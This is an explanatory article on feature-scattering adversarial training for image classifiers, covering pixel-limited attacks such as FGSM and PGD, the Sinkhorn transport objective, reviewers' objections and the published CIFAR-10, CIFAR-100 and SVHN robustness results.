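# Feature-scattering adversarial training for image classifiers: design, claimed robustness and results under stronger attacks

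## Adversarial attacks within a pixel limit, and training against them

Feature-scattering adversarial training trains image classifiers to label images correctly even after someone has tampered with them. Zhang and Wang (2019) proposed it in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* as an alternative to ordinary adversarial training. It perturbs the training images without using their labels, by moving the features of a whole batch away from their original positions. The published accuracies under attack were far above those of earlier methods, but AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks published in 2020, eliminated that lead. Most of the disagreement is about how such attacks work and what it means when one fails.

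### Adversarial examples and the pixel limit

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. In images, the alteration is often too small to see. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after its pixel values were changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The paper attributes the effect to many small changes adding up. If a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight of average size m and sums the results, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with n, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

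The pixel limit, written ε, is the most that any pixel may change (strictly, any one of its three colour values). The attacker may change as many pixels as they like. The usual value is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, written 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. For an image x with true class y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example within the limit if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and the model's top class for } x' \text{ is not } y.$$

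The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Limiting it assumes that changes this small never alter what the picture shows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the limit matches real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand those attackers.

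Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and how the defence works, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send the model images and observe the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model, which often fool the target model too. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

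Three datasets come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-100: the same format with 100 classes, and so only 500 training images for each.
- SVHN: digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test images.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

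Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example within the limit, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that have no adversarial example within the limit, and a better attack can lower this figure but not raise it.

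The alternative is to prove a lower bound on robustness, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe as sound but much harder in practice. Most claims of robustness therefore rest on failed attacks, and such evidence has often been unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven owed their results to gradients that misled the attacks. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits the defenders had set.

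### FGSM and PGD

A white-box attack picks a loss L that is large when the model does badly and then changes the image so as to raise it. The cheapest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel the full distance ε that way. If the loss were linear within the limit, no attack could do better. It usually isn't, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

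$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack commonly starts from a random point within the limit and can be rerun from several starting points. "PGD-20" is PGD with twenty steps.

### Cross-entropy loss and margin loss

Both attacks need a loss. A classifier gives each class i a score z_i (a logit), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i. Two losses matter here:

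$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \text{margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss. The margin loss measures misclassification more directly, since it is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the true one. It goes back to Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven objectives while searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Cross-entropy did worst, producing changes up to about three times as large as those from the best objective. Many papers, including Zhang and Wang's, write "CW" for PGD run on the margin loss.

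An attack can move a pixel in opposite directions depending on which of the two losses it uses. For example, an image of a cat might have scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and 1.0 for frog. Raising one pixel by the full limit might add 0.3 to the dog score and subtract 0.9 from the frog score, while lowering it by the full limit would do the reverse.

| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Frog | Cross-entropy | Margin | Prediction |
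| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.78 | −0.2 | cat |
| Lowered to the limit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.92 | −0.1 | cat |
| Raised to the limit | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | +0.1 | dog |

The gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its current probability, here 0.37 for dog and 0.17 for frog. Raising the pixel therefore changes the loss at a rate of 0.37 × 0.3 − 0.17 × 0.9, or about −0.04, so an attack on cross-entropy lowers the pixel. This produces the highest cross-entropy in the table, but the model still classifies the image as a cat. The only wrong class included in the margin loss is the runner-up, dog, so an attack on that loss raises the pixel and makes the model misclassify the image.

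Random starts can change these outcomes. If the attack on cross-entropy starts more than a quarter of the way up the range, it also reaches the dog class, and if the attack on the margin loss starts in the lowest sixth, it moves toward the frog class and fails. But an evaluator who runs only the cross-entropy attack from the original image would wrongly count this image as robust.

Cross-entropy's second weakness is that its gradient almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain and p_y is close to 1. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel in ordinary computer arithmetic, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores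 by a constant made the attack work much better.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with FGSM, and the error rate under FGSM on a handwritten-digit task fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But one-step training protects mainly against one-step attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network this way on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. At a limit of 8, the network correctly classified 74.5% of one-step adversarial images but 3.0% of those made with the iterated version of the same attack.

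Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what the training ought to achieve:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attack solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ within the limit that increases the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the loss under that perturbation, which is the outer minimization. In practice, this means running PGD on each batch and then taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. From here on, "ordinary adversarial training" refers to this procedure.

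For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 45.8% under PGD-20 and 46.8% under 30 steps on the margin loss. The last two figures are reassuringly close, since those attacks maximize different losses.

The formula guarantees robustness only if PGD comes close to the true inner maximum, which nobody can check directly. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they tested with the loss they used, but it doesn't automatically apply to a network trained by a different method.

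### Label leaking and label smoothing

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and its single step is so regular that the network can learn to recognise it. The network can then infer the class from the perturbation without relying on the picture.

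They reported that the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps. The first finding is in some doubt, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same effect in networks whose training perturbations never involved the true label, and treats it as a natural result of adversarial training. This matters for feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang say avoids leaking because it creates its perturbations without labels.

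Label smoothing sounds similar and is unrelated. It is a deliberate change to the training target, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced to stop networks from becoming overconfident. Normally the target puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. Smoothing with strength s takes away a share s and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes:

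$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 1 - s + s/10 & \text{for the true class} \\ s/10 & \text{for each of the other nine} \end{cases}$$

The common setting s = 0.1 gives 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each wrong one. Zhang and Wang trained with s = 0.5, which gives 0.55 and 0.05. (Some implementations spread the share over the wrong classes only, which gives 0.5 and about 0.056.) Without smoothing, the ideal gap between the true-class score and each of the others is infinite. With smoothing, a network that matches its target exactly has a gap of ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 at s = 0.1 and ln(0.55/0.05) ≈ 2.4 at s = 0.5.

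### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A model masks its gradients when they mislead attacks even though adversarial examples still exist within the pixel limit. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), real robustness moves the boundary between classes further from the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary in place and changes the gradient so that it no longer points toward it. Training can produce masking even if nobody intends it.

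One of Gomes's CIFAR-10 networks, trained on FGSM images with a limit of 16/255, is a clear example of a model that resists FGSM but not PGD. Its accuracy rose from 71% on clean images to 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was 0% at both limits.

Athalye and colleagues list the behaviours that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more, so if the extra knowledge hurts, the gradients are probably bad.
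- One-step attacks beat iterated ones. The iterated attack has probably got stuck on the way.
- Accuracy does not fall as the pixel limit grows. A larger limit allows every image that the smaller one did, plus many others.
- Unbounded attacks do not reach total success. With no limit the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, or into a picture of something else, and no classifier survives that.

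They add that random sampling within the limit should not turn up adversarial examples where a gradient attack has found none.

In this list, "unbounded" refers to a test of the gradients, so it does not matter if the final image is unrecognisable. Other papers use the word for attacks that drop the pixel limit but still try to produce a natural-looking image. Those attacks measure how the model classifies images that a person would accept.

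The defence in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) passes these checks. Its accuracy was 76.31% under one PGD step and 43.65% under twenty. Adversarial images made using another network left accuracy at 59.17%, so this black-box attack was weaker than twenty-step PGD, as it should be. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 43.65% at a pixel limit of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255.

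Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, though. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can satisfy their whole checklist, which includes most of these tests, and still be completely ineffective. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) documents a form of masking that the tests miss. The margin loss is the difference between two scores, and if the gradient of one dominates the other, the attack moves in a poor direction. Four defences with this problem underwent all five tests, and none of the results indicated masking, even though their published robustness was too high.

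## How feature-scattering training works

Zhang and Wang object that the attack in ordinary adversarial training uses the true labels and treats each image separately. Their attack ignores the labels and works on a whole batch together, but the weight update that follows still uses the true labels.

### The case against labels and single images

The main objection to using labels in the attack is label leaking, in which the network identifies the class from the perturbation instead of the picture. On their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), Zhang and Wang argue that an attack without labels avoids this. Such an attack does not encode the true label directly, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* reports leaking even without labels. A simpler remedy is for the attack to use the network's own prediction in place of the true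 label. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Zhang and Wang's paper noted this option and asked how PGD training without true labels would compare.

Real images fill only the data manifold, a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images. A label-based attack moves each image towards the decision boundary regardless of where the other images are. Zhang and Wang argue that this tilts the manifold where the boundary is close, shrinks it where the boundary is far away, and crowds many perturbed images into the same regions, so the network trains on a distorted copy of the dataset.

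Zhang and Wang describe feature scattering as more effective than random noise and less constrained than a label-based attack. They illustrate, but don't measure, their claim that it leaves the dataset closer to its original shape. Even if it does, it may simply be a weaker attack, because images near the decision boundary are the ones an attacker can exploit, and a training attack ought to find them.

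*Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial sinkhorn optimization* also argues against perturbing images one at a time, partly because such attacks can waste effort on images that the model already misclassifies. Its attacker has a single budget for shifting the whole dataset. Feature scattering instead lets the attack change every image up to the full pixel limit, and the batch affects the attack only through the quantity being maximized.

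### The transport distance between two batches

That quantity is a distance between two sets of feature vectors, one from the clean images and one from the perturbed images. The features are the network's scores just before the softmax, so on CIFAR-10 each image has ten of them. Write f(x) for the scores of image x. The cost of matching clean image i to perturbed image j is the cosine distance

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}$$

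The cost is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For a batch of n images, the costs form an n×n matrix.

A matching T specifies how much of each clean image goes to each perturbed image. Every clean image has a weight of 1/n to give away, every perturbed image must receive 1/n, and fractions are allowed. The transport distance is the total cost of the cheapest matching:

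$$D = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \tfrac1n,\quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \tfrac1n$$

Zhang and Wang's formula has general weights u and v where this one has 1/n. A reviewer could not find a definition of them and suggested 1/n as the natural choice. The released training code is consistent with that choice, since the call to the transport solver in *attack_methods.py* passes two sets of scores and two batch sizes but no weights.

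Finding the exact minimum means solving a linear programme with n² unknowns for every batch, which is slow. Zhang and Wang use the Sinkhorn algorithm instead, which solves a slightly different problem. Flamary, Courty and colleagues, in *Source code for ot.bregman._sinkhorn*, part of a Python library for optimal transport, define it as minimizing the transport cost plus an entropy term, under the same constraints on the rows and columns:

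$$\min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log T_{ij}$$

The entropy term favours spreading the weight over many pairs, and the regularization strength λ sets how much. The solution always has the form

$$T_{ij} = r_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}\, s_j$$

so the algorithm only has to find one multiplier per row and one per column. It rescales the rows until each adds up to 1/n, then the columns, then the rows again, and repeats until both hold.

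Zhang and Wang set λ to 0.01, which is small for costs that can reach 2. At this value, e^(−2/0.01) is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The tutorial *Advanced Topics on Sinkhorn Algorithm* warns that the plain version of the algorithm becomes unstable at small λ, and works with logarithms instead. A small λ also often brings the result close to a strict one-to-one matching. The documentation in uotod's *Balanced Sinkhorn from the Python Optimal Transport Library* explains that the method turns into the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best one-to-one assignment, as λ goes to zero. At any λ above zero, though, every clean image is matched to every perturbed one with at least a little weight. *Optimal Transport with Tempered Exponential Measures* contrasts these dense matchings with exact ones, which leave most pairs at zero.

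### A batch of two images

Suppose a network has just two scores, for cat and dog, and the batch holds one picture of each. The clean features are (1, 0) for the cat and (0, 1) for the dog. A perturbation turns the cat's features by 20 degrees towards the dog's, to (0.940, 0.342), and the dog's by 10 degrees towards the cat's, to (0.174, 0.985). The network still classifies both correctly. The costs are:

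| | Perturbed cat | Perturbed dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean cat | 0.060 | 0.826 |
| Clean dog | 0.658 | 0.015 |

Each clean image has a weight of ½ to send. If the clean cat sends t to the perturbed cat, the constraints fix everything else: the clean dog must also send t to the perturbed dog, and each sends ½ − t across. The total cost is

$$0.075\,t + 1.484\,(\tfrac12 - t) = 0.742 - 1.409\,t$$

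This is lowest at t = ½, where each image matches its own perturbed version, so the transport distance is about 0.038. A uniform matching, with t = ¼, gives 0.390.

Sinkhorn gives almost the same answer as the exact method. With λ = 0.01, it starts from e^(−C/λ), which is roughly 0.0025 and 0.22 for the images paired with their own perturbed versions, and 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻²⁹ for the cross pairs. Rescaling each row to add up to ½ makes each column add up to ½ almost exactly, so one sweep is enough. At λ = 1, only two thirds of each image's weight would go to its own perturbed version, and the matching cost would be 0.271.

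Coupling therefore has no effect in this batch. Each image is matched to its own perturbed version, so the transport distance is the average distance between each image and that version. Maximizing that average is the same as maximizing each distance separately, as an attack on single images would do.

### When the matching spreads over several images

A second cat added to the example has clean features at (0.996, 0.087), 5 degrees from the first cat's clean features. After perturbation, the second cat's features are at (0.906, 0.423), 25 degrees from the first cat's clean features.

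| | Perturbed cat 1 | Perturbed cat 2 | Perturbed dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean cat 1 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.826 |
| Clean cat 2 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.741 |
| Clean dog | 0.658 | 0.577 | 0.015 |

The lowest-cost matching still pairs every image with itself, at a cost of 0.045. Swapping the two cats would raise the cost only to 0.048, and at λ = 0.01 the entropy term outweighs a difference that small. Sinkhorn assigns 59% of each cat's weight to its own perturbed version, 41% to the other cat's, and almost nothing to the dog's. If the cats had identical clean features, the split would be exactly even. With only two images, each keeps more than 90% of its weight when swapping them would add more than about 0.044 to the sum of their two costs.

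In a trained network, images of the same class are the most likely to share weight. Training pushes the scores of all cat images towards the same target, which shrinks the cosine distances between them. If the scores for wrong classes stay near zero, the features of a cat image and a dog image are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine distance is close to 1 and they share hardly any weight. The attack therefore uses no labels, but it does use the network's scores, which increasingly separate the images by class as training goes on.

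The amount of coupling therefore depends on the batch. In a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, each image can share weight with about ten others of its class. In a batch of 100 CIFAR-100 images, each can share weight with about one, so the matching should be much closer to one-to-one. One of Zhang and Wang's reviewers suspected that batch size was important and asked for results at several sizes.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

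Zhang and Wang set out the whole training procedure as Algorithm 1. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Compute the scores of the clean images.
2. Start each perturbed image at a random point within the pixel limit, by adding noise between −ε and ε to every pixel.
3. Compute the scores of the perturbed images, the cost matrix, the matching and the transport distance D.
4. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises D, then clip it to within ε of its original value and to the valid range of pixel values.
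5. Take an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, with a smoothed version of their true labels as the target.

The attack in step 4 is

$$x'_i \leftarrow \Pi\big(x'_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_i} D)\big)$$

which has the same form as a PGD step, with D in place of the loss. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat, but Zhang and Wang used a single pass for their published models.

Feature scattering needs a random start, although FGSM does not. When the perturbed images equal the clean ones, the exact transport distance is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is also zero. Adding noise gives the attack a nonzero gradient to follow. In *attack_methods.py*, the random start is optional for the PGD attack, but the feature-scattering attack always uses it.

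Because the step is as long as the pixel limit, it produces large perturbations. For example, a pixel might have value 100, a limit of 8 and a gradient that points upward. If the noise starts the pixel at 103, the step takes it to 111 and clipping brings it back to 108. If the noise starts it at 95, the step takes it to 103. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient ends up shifted from its original value in the gradient's direction, unless it was already at the end of the valid range. About half the pixels land exactly on the limit, and the average change is three quarters of the limit.

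In the code, the attack runs on a copy of the network in evaluation mode, where batch normalization layers rescale each image's activations using stored averages. In training mode, these layers would use averages over the batch, so every image would influence the scores of the others. In evaluation mode, the matching is the only link between images during the attack. The function receives the labels at the start but uses them only after the attack, to build the smoothed target in step 5.

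The network is WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. Zhang and Wang trained it with a pixel limit of 8/255 and label smoothing of 0.5. The code scales pixels to run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so the evaluation script, *fs_eval.py*, writes the limit as 8/255 × 2.

### Whether the gradient passes through the matching

Step 4 requires the gradient of D. Changing a perturbed image affects D because it changes that image's costs and may also change the matching. One reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper found the description unclear and assumed that the algorithm computes the matching first and then holds it fixed.

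The code is consistent with both readings. *attack_methods.py* computes the gradient of the transport loss and does not freeze the matching itself, but the separate function that calculates the loss could freeze it. If it does not, the gradient also runs through the solver. *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (2022) lists the two common ways to compute such a gradient: automatic differentiation, which traces it back through the solver's operations, and implicit differentiation, which derives it from the conditions that the solution satisfies.

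For the exact transport distance, the gradient is the same whether or not it is taken through the matching, provided the lowest-cost matching is unique. Because that matching already minimizes the cost, any change in it caused by a small change in the inputs has no first-order effect on the cost. The same holds for Sinkhorn if the loss includes the entropy term. It does not hold in general if the loss is only the transport cost ΣTC, because Sinkhorn's matching minimizes the cost with the entropy term included.

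The gap can be large enough to reverse the attack. Take the two cats again, with clean features at 0 and 5 degrees, and suppose that the random start has moved them to 2 and 6 degrees. At λ = 0.01, perturbed cat 1 receives 57.6% of its weight from its own clean version and 42.4% from clean cat 2. Maximizing D pushes it away from both, which means forward from its own version at 0 degrees and backward from cat 2 at 5 degrees. With the matching fixed, the two pushes nearly cancel, up to a common factor:

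$$0.576 \times \sin 2^\circ - 0.424 \times \sin 3^\circ \approx -0.002$$

The attack moves cat 1 backward, towards its own clean features. Letting the gradient pass through the matching adds about 0.006, because moving forward makes the cats harder to tell apart and shifts weight onto the cross pairs, whose features are farther apart. The total is then about +0.004, so cat 1 moves forward instead. Both gradients are tiny, but the attack keeps only their signs, so each pixel would move by the full ε in one direction or the other.

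Images with no close neighbour in the batch move the same way under either reading. The ambiguity therefore matters only for images that the coupling affects, where anyone who reimplements the method from the formulas alone could get different perturbations.

### Cost per update

Most of the computing time goes to forward passes through the network, which compute scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Feature scattering with one attack step needs a forward pass on the clean images, a forward and a backward pass for the attack, and a forward and a backward pass for the weight update. Zhang and Wang compare it with ordinary adversarial training that uses seven attack steps.

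| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature scattering, one attack step | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, seven attack steps | 8 | 8 |
| Feature scattering, seven attack steps | 9 | 8 |

An update with feature scattering needs at least 5 passes, compared with at least 16 for the other attack, or a little under a third as many. For both attacks, *attack_methods.py* runs two extra forward passes on the clean images, which don't affect the perturbation. The Sinkhorn solver adds little computation, since each sweep rescales 10,000 transport costs for a batch of 100, while passing a single image through a network of this size takes billions of multiplications.

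A reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper objected that the method uses more computing power than PGD training when both take the same number of attack steps. The table's last row supports this, but the extra computation is only one forward pass and the solver. The method saves computation by taking a single attack step, and single-step training has performed poorly against iterated attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues found with FGSM.

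### Two objectives instead of one

Ordinary adversarial training is a min-max problem because the attack and the weight update work on the same loss. Feature-scattering training solves

$$\min_\theta \frac1n \sum_i L(\theta, x^*_i, y_i) \quad\text{where}\quad (x^*_1, \dots, x^*_n) = \arg\max D$$

with every perturbed image inside its pixel limit. The attack maximizes the transport distance, while the update minimizes the cross-entropy. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem: one optimization sits inside another, and each has its own objective. Min-max is the special case in which the two objectives coincide.

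The min-max formula guarantees robustness on the training images if the attack finds the true inner maximum and the resulting loss is small. The bilevel problem has no such guarantee even if the attack finds the exact maximum of D. All it provides is

$$L(\theta, x^*_i, y_i) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

Training lowers the left side, and the right side can stay as high as it was.

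How far apart the two sides can be depends on how well feature distance tracks the loss, and it is easy to construct cases where it tracks it badly. Suppose an image has three scores and the first belongs to the true class:

| | Scores | Distance from clean | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1.0, 0.9, 0.0 | 0 | 0.82 | right |
| Top two scores swapped | 0.9, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.006 | 0.92 | wrong |
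| 1 added to every score | 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 | 0.060 | 0.82 | right |

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns the feature vector by a wide angle, which gives a large cosine distance. The swap makes the network misclassify the image but produces about a tenth of that distance. If both changes were available, feature scattering would train on the harmless one. This mismatch supports a request by one of Zhang and Wang's reviewers, who asked them to motivate the use of cosine distance on these scores.

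Because the matching works across images, a perturbation can also cause misclassification without increasing the transport distance. In the earlier batch of one cat and one dog, a perturbation could exchange the two images' features completely, giving the cat (0, 1) and the dog (1, 0). The network would then misclassify both images, but the transport distance would be zero because each clean image would perfectly match the other image's perturbed version. If the two features turn towards each other at the same speed, the distance peaks when they meet at 45 degrees, on the decision boundary, and falls as they cross it. This will rarely affect a single step from a random start, since the solver computes the matching before the features have moved far, but it would matter more for an attack with many steps.

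The weight update also has a weaker justification. In a min-max problem, Danskin's theorem shows that the update can treat the perturbed images as fixed and still follow the correct gradient, provided the inner maximum is exact. The theorem doesn't cover feature scattering, because the perturbed images are chosen to maximize the transport distance instead of the training loss. Changing the weights changes which images maximize that distance, and the update ignores how this affects the loss.

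Training may reach weights for which the perturbations with the largest feature distance are harmless. The training loss is then low, even if other perturbations within the limit still fool the network. Min-max training has the same weakness when its attack fails to find the maximum loss, but feature scattering has it even when its attack finds the largest feature distance.

### What the claimed regularizer amounts to

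Zhang and Wang also present their method as a form of regularization, meaning that it adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss, and they stress that this penalty couples all the inputs. To see where the penalty comes from, split the loss on a perturbed image into the loss on the clean image and the change that the perturbation δ causes:

$$L(x_i + \delta_i) \approx L(x_i) + \delta_i \cdot \nabla_x L(x_i)$$

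With FGSM, δ follows the signs of the loss gradient, so the last term, the penalty, equals ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. It can't be negative, and minimizing it makes the loss less sensitive to every pixel.

With feature scattering, δ follows the signs of the gradient of D instead of the loss gradient. Take an image with two pixels, a loss gradient of (3, −1) and a limit of 1 on the change to each pixel. FGSM moves the pixels by (+1, −1) and adds 4 to the loss. If D increases with both pixels, feature scattering moves them by about (+1, +1) and adds 2. If the gradient of D points the opposite way from the loss gradient, feature scattering moves them by (−1, +1) and subtracts 4, so the network trains on an easier image than the clean one. How much this training protects the network depends on how often the two gradients agree, which needs to be measured in experiments.

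The penalty depends on all the inputs because the matching does. This is a modest claim, since any rule that based an image's perturbation on the rest of the batch would couple the inputs in the penalty, even one that copied the noise from the next image. When the matching is one-to-one, the coupling disappears and the penalty splits into a separate term for each image.

### Labels, coupling and smoothing

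Feature-scattering training differs from ordinary adversarial training in at least three ways: the attack uses no labels, the matching couples the images in a batch, and the training target is heavily smoothed. A reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper noted that the label-free attack and the coupling are distinct ideas and asked for a clearer separation of their effects. Another had never seen smoothing this strong in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and asked them to apply it to ordinary adversarial training too. The variants that would isolate each ingredient are:

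| Training method | Labels in the attack | Coupling | Smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | yes | no | none |
| Ordinary with smoothing | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Each image matched only to itself | no | no | 0.5 |
| Feature scattering without smoothing | no | yes | none |
| Feature scattering | no | yes | 0.5 |

Comparing the last row with the third isolates the effect of the coupling, and Zhang and Wang ran that test. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the smoothing. The effect of the label-free attack is harder to isolate because matching each image to itself differs from ordinary training with smoothing in its use of labels, in what the attack maximizes and, at Zhang and Wang's settings, in taking one step instead of seven. A fair test would give both attacks the same number of steps.

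Label smoothing at a strength of 0.5 trains the network to avoid very confident predictions, even correct ones. On CIFAR-10, the target probability for the true class is 0.55, and a network that matches the target exactly has a loss of about 1.68. The loss rises to 3.07 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly, which is worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving all ten classes the same probability. Training therefore keeps the gap between the scores of right and wrong classes close to 2.4, on both perturbed and clean images.

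## The authors' tests and the reviewers' objections

Zhang and Wang trained the network WRN-28-10 with feature scattering and compared it with three baselines: normal training on clean images, ordinary adversarial training with seven attack steps, and bilateral adversarial training, their earlier method, which perturbs the labels as well as the images. The pixel limit was 8/255. Feature scattering ran for 200 passes over the data, while normal training and ordinary adversarial training ran for 100. According to Zhang and Wang, those two had stopped improving by then, and feature scattering benefited from the longer run.

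### Accuracy under white-box attacks

The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD on the cross-entropy loss and PGD on the margin loss (the "CW" of Zhang and Wang's tables, which isn't Carlini and Wagner's original attack). These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 95.6 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
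| Ordinary adversarial | 85.7 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial | 91.2 | 70.7 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

Feature scattering was almost 26 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under PGD-20, the comparison Zhang and Wang emphasize, and 15 points more accurate under the strongest attack. It also lost less accuracy on clean images, under 6 points compared with 10.

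The baseline looks fair, since Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% under PGD-20 for their own network, within a point of Zhang and Wang's figure for it. But TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images, had already done better. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Zhang and Wang's paper, put their gain over this previous best result at 4 points.

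Feature scattering also came out ahead on the other two datasets:

| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, ordinary adversarial | 93.9 | 68.4 | 47.9 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| SVHN, bilateral | 94.1 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 50.3 | – | 48.9 |
| SVHN, feature scattering | 96.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 50.8 |
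| CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial | 59.9 | 28.5 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100, bilateral | 68.2 | 60.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 | – | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 73.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 30.6 |

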